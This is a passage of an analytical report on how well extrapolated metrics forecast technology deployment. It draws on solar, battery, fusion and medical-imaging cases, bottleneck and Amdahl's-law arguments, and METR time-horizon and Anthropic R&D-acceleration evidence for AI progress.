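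Wright's law and Moore's law predict costs about equally well because production usually grows exponentially while cost falls exponentially. Suppose cost falls as *e*^(−*at*) and cumulative production grows as *e*^(*gt*), where *t* is time. Eliminating *t* makes cost proportional to production raised to the power −*a*/*g*, which is Wright's law. If cost falls at a rate of 10% a year and production grows at 30%, the power is −1/3, and cost falls by 21% with each doubling of production. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether time or production causes the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also found that Wright's law did only slightly better and that the two laws were usually wrong in the same direction.

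The typical error grows with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues' forecast range for home solar electricity was a factor of two either way after 11 years and about a factor of five after 21 years.

Farmer and Lafond ran the same kind of test on their 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of prices. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

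*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate, and the second from a mistaken estimate of the trend itself. With *m* = 5, the expression is 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a 20-year one, so the typical error roughly triples. With 16 yearly changes, the 20-year value falls to 45. The actual errors grew at about the rate the model predicts. They were larger throughout than this simple version implies, because one year's shock tends to carry over into the next, and a corrected version fitted well. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

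Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes their method look better than it would have been in use. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. They judged this from the complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. The 13 included petrol, crude oil and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14% a year in their data. Someone choosing technologies in 1970 might well have picked nuclear power as a likely success. Experts did no better, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

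*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts from experts and from models that extrapolate past trends, made as of various past years, with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models' central estimates were closer to the true cost than the experts', and their ranges included it more often. Every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. That differs from Farmer and Lafond's finding for long forecasts, possibly because the six technologies are a narrow sample from a period when several of them improved unusually fast.

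Way and colleagues applied a method they had tested on more than 50 technologies to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (which use electricity to make hydrogen). They found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels. Their cost forecasts depend on how much of each technology is deployed, so they don't predict deployment dates by themselves.

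All four tests concern the cost of technologies that had already been on sale for years. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. None of the four tested whether a metric can predict when a technology will first go on sale. Meng and colleagues' models could not have replaced the experts for that question, because expert opinion is often the only source for emerging technologies, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out.

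### What separates the cases

| Technology | Metric | Product already on sale? | Forecast | What the metric left out | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless cars | Miles between interventions, up fourfold in a year to 5,100 | No | Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Driving without a supervisor, fleets, remote staff, permits | About 4,000 Waymo cars in October 2026 |
| Medical image reading | F1 score of 0.435, against 0.387 for radiologists | No | AI better than radiologists by 2021–2026, so no need to train more | Accuracy in other hospitals, liability, payment, radiologists' other work | About 10% more US radiologists than ten years ago; half use AI |
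| Drug discovery | Sequencing cost, down 57% a year | Sequencing yes, the drugs no | Gene-based drugs for common diseases by 2020 | Whether a target matters to patients | A few such drugs; research far less productive than in 1950 |
| Solar modules | Price per watt, down 10% a year | Yes | 27 cents in 2024 (2013 dollars) | Installation and wiring | About 7 cents |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Price per kilowatt-hour, down 8–14% a year | Yes | $120–170 in 2024 | Costs of the rest of the car | $115 |

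The unit price of a product already on sale predicts deployment far better than a performance score from before the first sale. A sale is evidence that the product meets every requirement of at least one group of buyers, including requirements nobody thought to measure. As the price falls, more buyers find the product worth having. A performance score from before the first sale tracks one requirement and doesn't show how close the others are to being met. Fusion is still at this stage and has no price series, so researchers had to infer its experience rate from other technologies.

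The most useful metric for forecasting a technology's deployment can change. Waymo sells hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so a forecast of its 2028 fleet can now extrapolate from rides and cars and ignore interventions. That forecast could still be wrong, because a plan to grow fivefold in 14 months depends on factories and financing, but it would at least be based on deployment itself.

These five cases can't give a failure rate. People remember Hinton's advice because it turned out badly, and they would have forgotten it if AI had replaced radiologists on schedule. Solar power is just as famous for beating its forecasts. The systematic tests have the opposite bias, because a technology that never reached the market leaves no price series to test. A fair estimate would need a list of forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known.

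*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) examines the technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs. It rates the magazine's forecasts as poor and suggests that the editors may have paid too much attention to new science. It proposes watching components that have already improved rapidly for decades, such as computer chips, and asking which new products they are about to make affordable.

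## Why does extrapolating one metric tend to give dates that are too early?

In the cases so far, forecasters who extrapolated a test score mostly named dates that were too early, whereas random error would have made about as many too late. This is partly because one metric doesn't measure everything else that has to be ready. The rest of the bias comes from which metrics people choose to extrapolate and which promises attract money.

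### The last requirement sets the date

The argument has four steps:

1. People can deploy a technology only once it meets several requirements.
2. Deployment therefore has to wait for whichever requirement takes longest.
3. A technical metric tracks one requirement, or part of one.
4. The date when the metric reaches its threshold is therefore the earliest possible date. It is the actual date only if the metric tracks the requirement that takes longest.

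The fastest schedule in the American fusion plan of 1976 had a demonstration reactor running around 1990. The triple product would also have reached ignition around then if it had kept improving at the pace it held until 1984. The blanket, the walls and everything else would have had to be ready at almost the same time as the plasma.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Ortt and Kamp (2022), in *A technological innovation system framework to formulate niche introduction strategies for companies*, list seven things a radically new technology needs before it spreads widely: performance, an acceptable price, a production system, complementary products and services, a network of cooperating companies, customers, and supporting institutions. A performance score covers only the first. If any of the seven is missing or doesn't fit the others, it holds up wide adoption. The list is weak evidence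 for step 1 because Ortt and Kamp defined the seven so that a missing or mismatched one would hold up adoption, though they did refine the list against nine technologies, from nylon to offshore wind turbines.

To see how much the other requirements matter, suppose a technology has five, and separate teams work on all of them at once. Each has a median completion time of 10 years, meaning an even chance of being ready by then. Suppose also that the times are exponentially distributed, so a team's chance of finishing in the coming year stays the same however long it has been working. A requirement still unmet after 10 years then has a median of 10 more years to go, much like fusion in the old joke. The chance that a given requirement is ready by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/10). If the five are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is

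(1 − 2^(−*t*/10))⁵

At 10 years this is 1/32, or about 3%. It reaches 50% at

*t* = −10 × log₂(1 − 0.5^(1/5)) ≈ 29 years

Predicting the metric perfectly would barely help. Even if a forecaster knew that one requirement would be ready in exactly 10 years, the median time until all five were ready would still be 26.5 years.

| Number of requirements | Median if teams work on all at once (years) | Median if each must wait for the one before (years) |
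| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 | 39 |
| 5 | 29 | 67 |
| 10 | 39 | 139 |

The right-hand column shows the worse case, in which the requirements are met one after another and their durations add up. Drug development is partly like this, since a company has to find a molecule before it can test it on patients. In the best case, the requirements are perfectly correlated, so all five are ready on the same day and the median stays at 10 years.

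These delays are large because the exponential distribution is very spread out. If each team expected to finish in 10 years, with a standard deviation of two years, the median for all five to finish would be only 12.3 years. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* similarly describes PERT, a method managers use to estimate their chance of finishing on time, as badly overoptimistic when parallel lines of work have similar average lengths and large variances.

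Schedulers call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. A milestone that needs both has a 36% chance, and adding a third such test cuts it to 22%. On one US Coast Guard ship, 57 lines of work led to a single delivery milestone, and a management review had identified one risk. Even if each line had a 99% chance of being on time, independent of the others, the milestone would have had only a 56% chance.

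### Requirements that turn up late

The calculation assumes that forecasters know all the requirements, but some become visible only after researchers have met earlier ones. In the early 1990s, many surgeons expected to transplant pig organs into people soon. The main known obstacle was hyperacute rejection, in which the patient's immune system destroys the organ almost at once. Giving pigs human genes to make their tissue look less foreign was a promising solution, and one British company expected clinical trials in 1996.

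Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, interviewed people involved in pig-organ transplantation after the optimism had faded. A company researcher recalled the belief that pig organs would behave like human transplants once hyperacute rejection was solved, and a government regulator had likewise expected "plain sailing" after that step. Instead, researchers ran into further immune barriers. An organ has to survive hyperacute rejection before anyone can study the next barrier, so even a careful forecaster in 1992 might have left the later ones out.

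Work on a problem discovered late also starts late, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table. Forecasters can account for this only roughly, for example by looking at how many surprises similar technologies had.

### Easy measurements and early promises

People extrapolate the metrics they have, which tend to be easy to collect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* guesses that, by March 2026, AI agents had a 50% chance of completing easily checked software tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. Its guess for the length of tasks they could complete with 90% reliability is much lower. In January, the longest horizon on METR's tasks had been about five hours. Tasks that are easy to check are also easy to put in a benchmark, so benchmarks probably lean towards the work that AI does best.

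Forecasters are also drawn to whichever metric is rising fastest. In the example with five requirements, the median time until the earliest one is ready is two years. Someone who extrapolated only that requirement would forecast two years for the whole technology instead of 29.

Early dates also bring in money. Brown and Michael argue that entrepreneurs gain at once when a promise raises their company's share price, while investors, patients and policymakers are usually the ones harmed if it fails. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to a newer field. One biotechnology researcher told them "the pressure is to hype". Brown and Michael also suggest that people who do the research are less certain about it than people who use the results, and that a scientist can be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors.

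*Failed technology futures* (2000), a survey of old forecasts about information technology and transport, treats the shift from sweeping promises to sober assessments as inherent in technological development, because promises help shape what people build. On that view, dates that are too early are normal in a young field, even when forecasters are honest.

Competition for funding can produce early dates even when every estimate is honest. Suppose a technology will arrive in 2045, and five teams make unbiased estimates with a standard deviation of five years. If a funder backs the team with the earliest date, that date will on average be almost six years too early. Fusion companies that raise money based on their projected dates are in a similar competition, and they are also tempted to give earlier dates than they believe.

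### An uncertain threshold

Suppose now that a metric does track the last requirement, but nobody is sure what value it has to reach. If the true threshold is *k* times the assumed one, and the metric doubles every *d* years, the date moves by

log₂(*k*) × *d* years

If a forecast underestimates the level a metric must reach by a factor of 100, the metric needs another 6.6 doublings. The forecast date is then 13 years too early if the metric doubles every two years, and a little over two years too early if it doubles every four months. Nuckolls's estimate of the laser energy needed for fusion was 2,000 times too low, or 11 doublings, which would make a forecast 22 years too early at a two-year doubling time.

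Guesses about thresholds can be too high or too low, so they don't necessarily make dates too early on average. The dates probably are too early when forecasters assume the threshold is the score at which a machine matches people on a test, because hospitals and regulators wanted much more than that from AI that reads scans.

Mistakes about the growth rate have more lopsided effects. Suppose ten doublings remain and a forecaster expects half a doubling a year, which gives a wait of 20 years. If the true rate is three quarters of a doubling a year, the wait is about 13 years, seven fewer than forecast. If it is a quarter of a doubling a year, the wait is 40 years, 20 more than forecast.

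When a metric grows fast, an error in the threshold changes the forecast date relatively little, but the growth does not speed up other requirements. If a hundredfold error in the threshold shifts the date by two years and a factory takes ten years to plan and build, the forecaster's time is better spent studying the factory.

### The limit on speeding up part of a process

Some forecasters expect the remaining requirements to arrive quickly because new tools will speed up the work. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl described the limit on this in 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

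1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If 80% of the work becomes instant and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job goes five times faster, so a ten-year project would still take two years.

Speeding up one part of a job saves much less time overall if that part was a small share of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, considers a job in which writing the design code is 20% of the work. Writing it 20 times faster makes the whole job 1.235 times faster, and even writing it instantly would make the job only 1.25 times faster. A ten-year project would therefore take about eight years, while applying the 20-fold figure to the whole project would give a forecast of six months. If finished code was already waiting for a reviewer, writing it faster may save no time. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that AI gives reviewers more to inspect, including plausible mistakes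 that have to be fixed later.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this loss in software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of code changes but published only 30% more releases. By Amdahl's formula, these figures imply that AI sped up about 36% of the work, so even if that work became instant, releases would rise by only about 56%. A 2026 blog post about the paper, with the same title, finds a share of 32 to 36% for each of three generations of tools.

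Economists call the steps that stay slow "weak links", and these may limit whole economies too. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth still stayed at around 2% a year, though someone extrapolating computing power in 1970 might well have predicted an unrecognisable economy.

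### How the gap can shrink

The 29-year figure depends on the five requirements being independent, but a general advance can meet several at once. If one advance meets three of the five, only three separate events remain, and the median falls to 23 years. AI is a plausible case, because a model that learns to write code may also learn to test and review it. Demirer and his co-authors found that autocomplete, which only helps with writing code, raised releases by 10%. Agents that also handle later stages brought the total increase to 30%.

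*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) gives a reason such gains may come suddenly. In its model, a firm can hand AI several consecutive steps as a chain, including some that people do better than AI. The firm's gain depends on whether the steps AI can do are next to each other, and the returns to better AI can dip before they rise. A forecaster who saw little benefit from several improvements could therefore be wrong to expect little from the next one.

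A dispute about economic growth also centers on how quickly automation reaches the last weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, simulate an economy whose output cannot exceed that of its weakest link. In their simulation, if AI continues past trends, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

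Money can also move to the bottleneck. If each team that finishes in the five-requirement example passes its budget to the remaining teams, and their speed rises in proportion to their budgets, the median falls from 29 years to 13, not far above the 10 years for a single requirement. If speed rises only with the square root of the budget, so that five times the money makes a team 2.2 times faster, the median is 19 years. This may be the most serious objection to the argument, and its strength depends on how much the extra money speeds up the work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research resources or the means to divide and coordinate the work. Its author thinks that resources have usually been scarcer, which supports the objection. However, extra money can't shorten fusion's wall tests.

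Workers can also shift their effort. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, because the other work would have filled the whole day. The eightfold rise suggests that researchers found uses for more code per hour of other work. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa estimates that their total output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, which exceeds Amdahl's ceiling of 2.

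Colleagues at METR disagree with Kwa, who acknowledges that the new code may be wordier or less useful than the old. The estimate also conflicts with the GitHub study on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one kind of work can replace another and is 0 when inputs must come in fixed proportions. Kwa argues for at least 0.5, while Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate 0.25. At 0.25, Kwa's equations would require AI to speed up coding more than 100-fold, so either the two numbers describe different things or many of the extra lines of code add little.

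People may also use faster tools to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that John Gustafson made this point against Amdahl in 1988. The effect helps explain how output can grow a great deal, but when a requirement is one fixed job, such as a clinical trial, a company doesn't meet it any sooner by running more trials.

Finally, some products are useful long before they meet every requirement. Ortt and Kamp recommend that companies start with a niche of customers who have unusual needs or can afford a high price. Satellites were such a niche for solar cells, and the suburbs of Phoenix were one for Waymo. Suppose the first customers would accept a product that meets any three of the five requirements. After 10 years each requirement has an even chance of being ready, so the chance that at least three are ready is one half. The median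 for first deployment is then 10 years, the same as for a single requirement. Extrapolated dates are therefore much more likely to be too early for wide adoption than for first deployment.

### When one metric is enough

One metric can give a usable date if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **The other requirements are already in place.** The best evidence is that people are paying for the product, or for one that differs only in the measured quality.
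- **The metric includes the other requirements.** The price of a finished product does this to a large extent, because the seller has to cover the cost of meeting them. A milestone can do it too. In an online discussion, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter defends the milestones of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, on the ground that a "superhuman coder" has to beat human engineers at every engineering task, including the one AI finds hardest. That definition answers the objection about bottlenecks, but a forecaster then has to chart the weakest skill, which is harder than charting an average score.
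- **One advance drives all the requirements.** They then arrive at about the same time, as in the case of perfect correlation.
- **The first customers need only what the metric measures.** The date then applies to those customers and nobody else.

In each case, the trend also has to last until it reaches the threshold, and the forecaster has to know the threshold closely enough that log₂(*k*) × *d* is tolerably few years. These conditions held for using solar module prices to forecast future module prices, but not to forecast the cost of home solar electricity.

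Even if none of the conditions holds, the extrapolated date can still rule out earlier dates. Post's 1971 forecast of fusion applications in the 1980s was too early even by the trend in the triple product, which was on course to reach ignition only around 1990. Post could not have known that trend in 1971, but anyone who repeated the forecast in 1980 could have checked it against the trend.

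## How well have benchmark and compute trends forecast AI progress?

Many AI forecasts cover only a year or two, so people can already check them against what happened. Forecasters who expected a jump in 2025 were too early, and those who extended the long-run trend into 2026 predicted progress later than it came.

### How forecasters turn a trend into a date

The best-known forecast based on training compute is from 2020. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many operations it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew the number, so Cotra based the estimates on biology. The lowest, about 10²⁴ operations, was a guess at how many a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was for all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra then estimated when a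 developer could afford each amount, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Weighting the results gave a median date of about 2050.

The lowest and highest estimates of the threshold are 56 doublings apart. If effective compute (training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms) doubled once a year, the choice of threshold could move the date by 56 years. Algorithms have also improved faster than Cotra expected. Cotra's 2020 report assumed they would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of about six a year. By 2022, Cotra had already moved the median forecast to about 2040. Nobody can check the threshold itself until someone builds such an AI.

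Time-horizon forecasts use task length as the threshold instead of a biological one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the revised version of METR's original paper, gives OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. It reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.5 doublings above o3, so at seven months per doubling an AI agent would reach it in early 2029. The weak step is choosing a month as the threshold, because nobody knows what an agent with that horizon could replace. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people who share the graph for often implying that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

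Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the scenario *AI 2027* one period at a time, drawing on trends, war games and expert comments. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the AI they described, but their median dates were somewhat later because their distributions had a long tail of late dates.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, also has a model that forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, see large weaknesses in that method, because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree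 about how much horizon growth speeds up as effective compute rises. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers, and extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and the target is 5 times, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 0.5 to 4, which is three doublings.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Each member decides privately which trends matter, so outsiders can check a panel's answer but not the threshold or growth rate behind it.

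### Seven months or four?

Ho and colleagues point out that METR's 2025 data supported two doubling times, seven months over the whole period and about four months from 2024 on. The table extends both trends from o3. It starts from METR's first estimate for that model, 92 minutes, because METR measured GPT-5 the same way.

| Published by METR | Model | Measured 50% horizon (hours) | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend |
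| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About 40 | 10 | 42 |

GPT-5's horizon matched the trend in which horizons double every seven months. Fifteen months later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was four times as long as that trend predicted, and almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicted. The seven-month trend would have taken another 14 months to reach Astra's horizon, although it had looked like the more careful choice because it was based on six years of data.

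The later rows are rougher than the earlier ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also changed its tasks in the November update, adding some that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which gives the current doubling time as about 3.6 months.

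These uncertainties affect forecast dates less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by about four months at the current pace. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one.

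If time horizons double every 3.6 months, GPT-6 Astra's successors would reach a horizon of one working month in about seven months, around mid-2027. That is a year and a half earlier than the date projected from the trend of doubling every seven months.

Cotra doubts that the metric will mean much by then. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but they can divide most month-long software projects into smaller pieces. Agents that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take a person two months. Still, it is a reason to think agents could handle the projects people care about well before the metric reaches the length of those projects.

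### Forecasts that have come due

Scoring forecasts fairly requires separate judgments of benchmark results, what AI can do outside benchmarks, and sales and use. The table does this for eight of them.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research recalls seeing good arguments for very fast progress in 2025. Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* scenario with OpenAI and Google data on the tasks AI completes inside those companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. At the end of 2024, the forecasting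 site AI Digest surveyed people about what they expected in 2025.

| Target | Forecast | Outcome | Compared with forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022: 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold-medal scores in July 2025 | Sooner |
| Benchmark | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025: 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real programs, by the end of August 2025 | 75% | Later |
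| Benchmark | Greenblatt, early 2025: possibly an 8-hour horizon by about August | 2 hours 17 minutes | Later |
| Benchmark | Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November | Sooner |
| Capability | Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | About 1.7 times at Anthropic, on METR's estimate | Sooner |
| Capability | *AI 2027*: horizon at 80% success, set against OpenAI's own work | Forecast 111 times too long, according to Naam | Later |
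| Use | Altman: agents join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Companies sold and used coding agents; little visible change in output | Half on time |
| Revenue | AI Digest survey: about $16 billion a year for leading AI companies at the end of 2025 | About $30 billion | Sooner |

Growth in AI time horizons has sped up a little every year. Greenblatt gives a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and the figure reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Forecasters who assume the last doubling time will hold are therefore somewhat too slow, and those who expect a sudden jump are too fast. In August 2025 a commenter on tdo's LessWrong page noted that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of that year, when GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. SWE-bench scores had risen 11 points since the scenario came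 out, about half the rise it predicted. The *AI 2027* team graded its 2025 numbers early the next year and put actual progress at about 65% of the forecast pace.

In March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra overcorrected, guessing that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure them. Going from 40 to 100 hours takes almost five more months at the current pace.

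Naam's comparison is the least favorable to the trend forecasters. Naam also converted current models' benchmark scores into time horizons, which came out 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's, so the problem isn't confined to one scenario. The usual explanation for such a gap is that work inside companies is messier than test tasks. Naam reports that the gap is growing.

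Altman's forecast shows why the event needs a definition. It was right as a forecast of first deployment, because companies were paying for coding agents in 2025. But changing the output of companies in general is closer to wide adoption. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found only 30% more software releases even among programmers, the heaviest users of AI tools.

Revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, and its growth rate has risen too. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Much of that rise may come from Anthropic's growing share of the total, since OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Suppose two companies earn 80 and 20 and grow at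 steady rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold. Their total grows 4.8-fold in the first year, 6.2-fold in the second and 7.9-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. A forecast extrapolated from the total's past growth would be too low every year until the faster company dominated. After that, the forecast would depend on whether that company could keep growing tenfold.

### What training compute can predict

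To get a longer series than any single benchmark gives, Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them. They assumed that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* depends on the gap between the model's capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = *σ*(*α* × (*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, and *α* reflects how varied the benchmark's questions are. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models puts the models on one scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

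Capability also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *F*, for models built with the same methods:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

Better algorithms raise *b*. With Ho and colleagues' average *k* of 0.168, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by compute alone would have taken about 500 times as much compute. They estimate that *b* rose by about 0.30 a year, so better algorithms accounted for more than half of the yearly gain of 0.55. The remaining 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. Together, the two gains imply that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. At that pace it would cross the whole range of Cotra's biological estimates in about 12 years, so uncertainty about the threshold matters far less than it seemed to in 2020.

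The split between compute and algorithms is shaky because *k* comes from just three generations of Meta's Llama models. The savings are estimated at sixfold a year but could be anything from none to fiftyfold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has better data, and he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, some of them at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Training compute is therefore a poor metric for outsiders to extrapolate, because they don't know its present value, let alone its threshold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is unaffected if outsiders overestimate compute by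 the same factor every year, but if the overestimate has been growing, algorithms have improved faster than the sixfold figure suggests.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas. A forecast can therefore treat compute as a driver of algorithmic progress as well as model size, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) do in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Since time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the growth of horizons is proportional to the growth of compute, and would slow if compute growth slowed. Their model assumes there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves AI faster and faster without more hardware. Evidence from Anthropic now casts some doubt on that assumption.

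### Faster progress at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks ending on 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

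The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period was already fast, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier 90% acceleration in April 2024.

Other choices give weaker results. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues also tested how well their method detects a change of pace. In simulated data, it usually found a doubling within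 three months, but it also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the cases where there was none.

METR had evidence beyond the index, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

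METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If that holds up, it is evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' proportional link between compute and capability, at least within one company. It also suggests that a forecast based on compute alone would have missed the acceleration.

AI's effect on researchers must be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

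1. Capability depends on training compute and on algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for the total to double its pace.
2. Researchers need both labour and experiments to improve algorithms. If the two matter equally and experiments don't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, 4 to 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find, so after months at the faster pace the uplift has to be higher still, perhaps 10 times.

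Anthropic employees informally report an uplift of about 12, which provides some support. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and step 2 depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

### The dates move nearer

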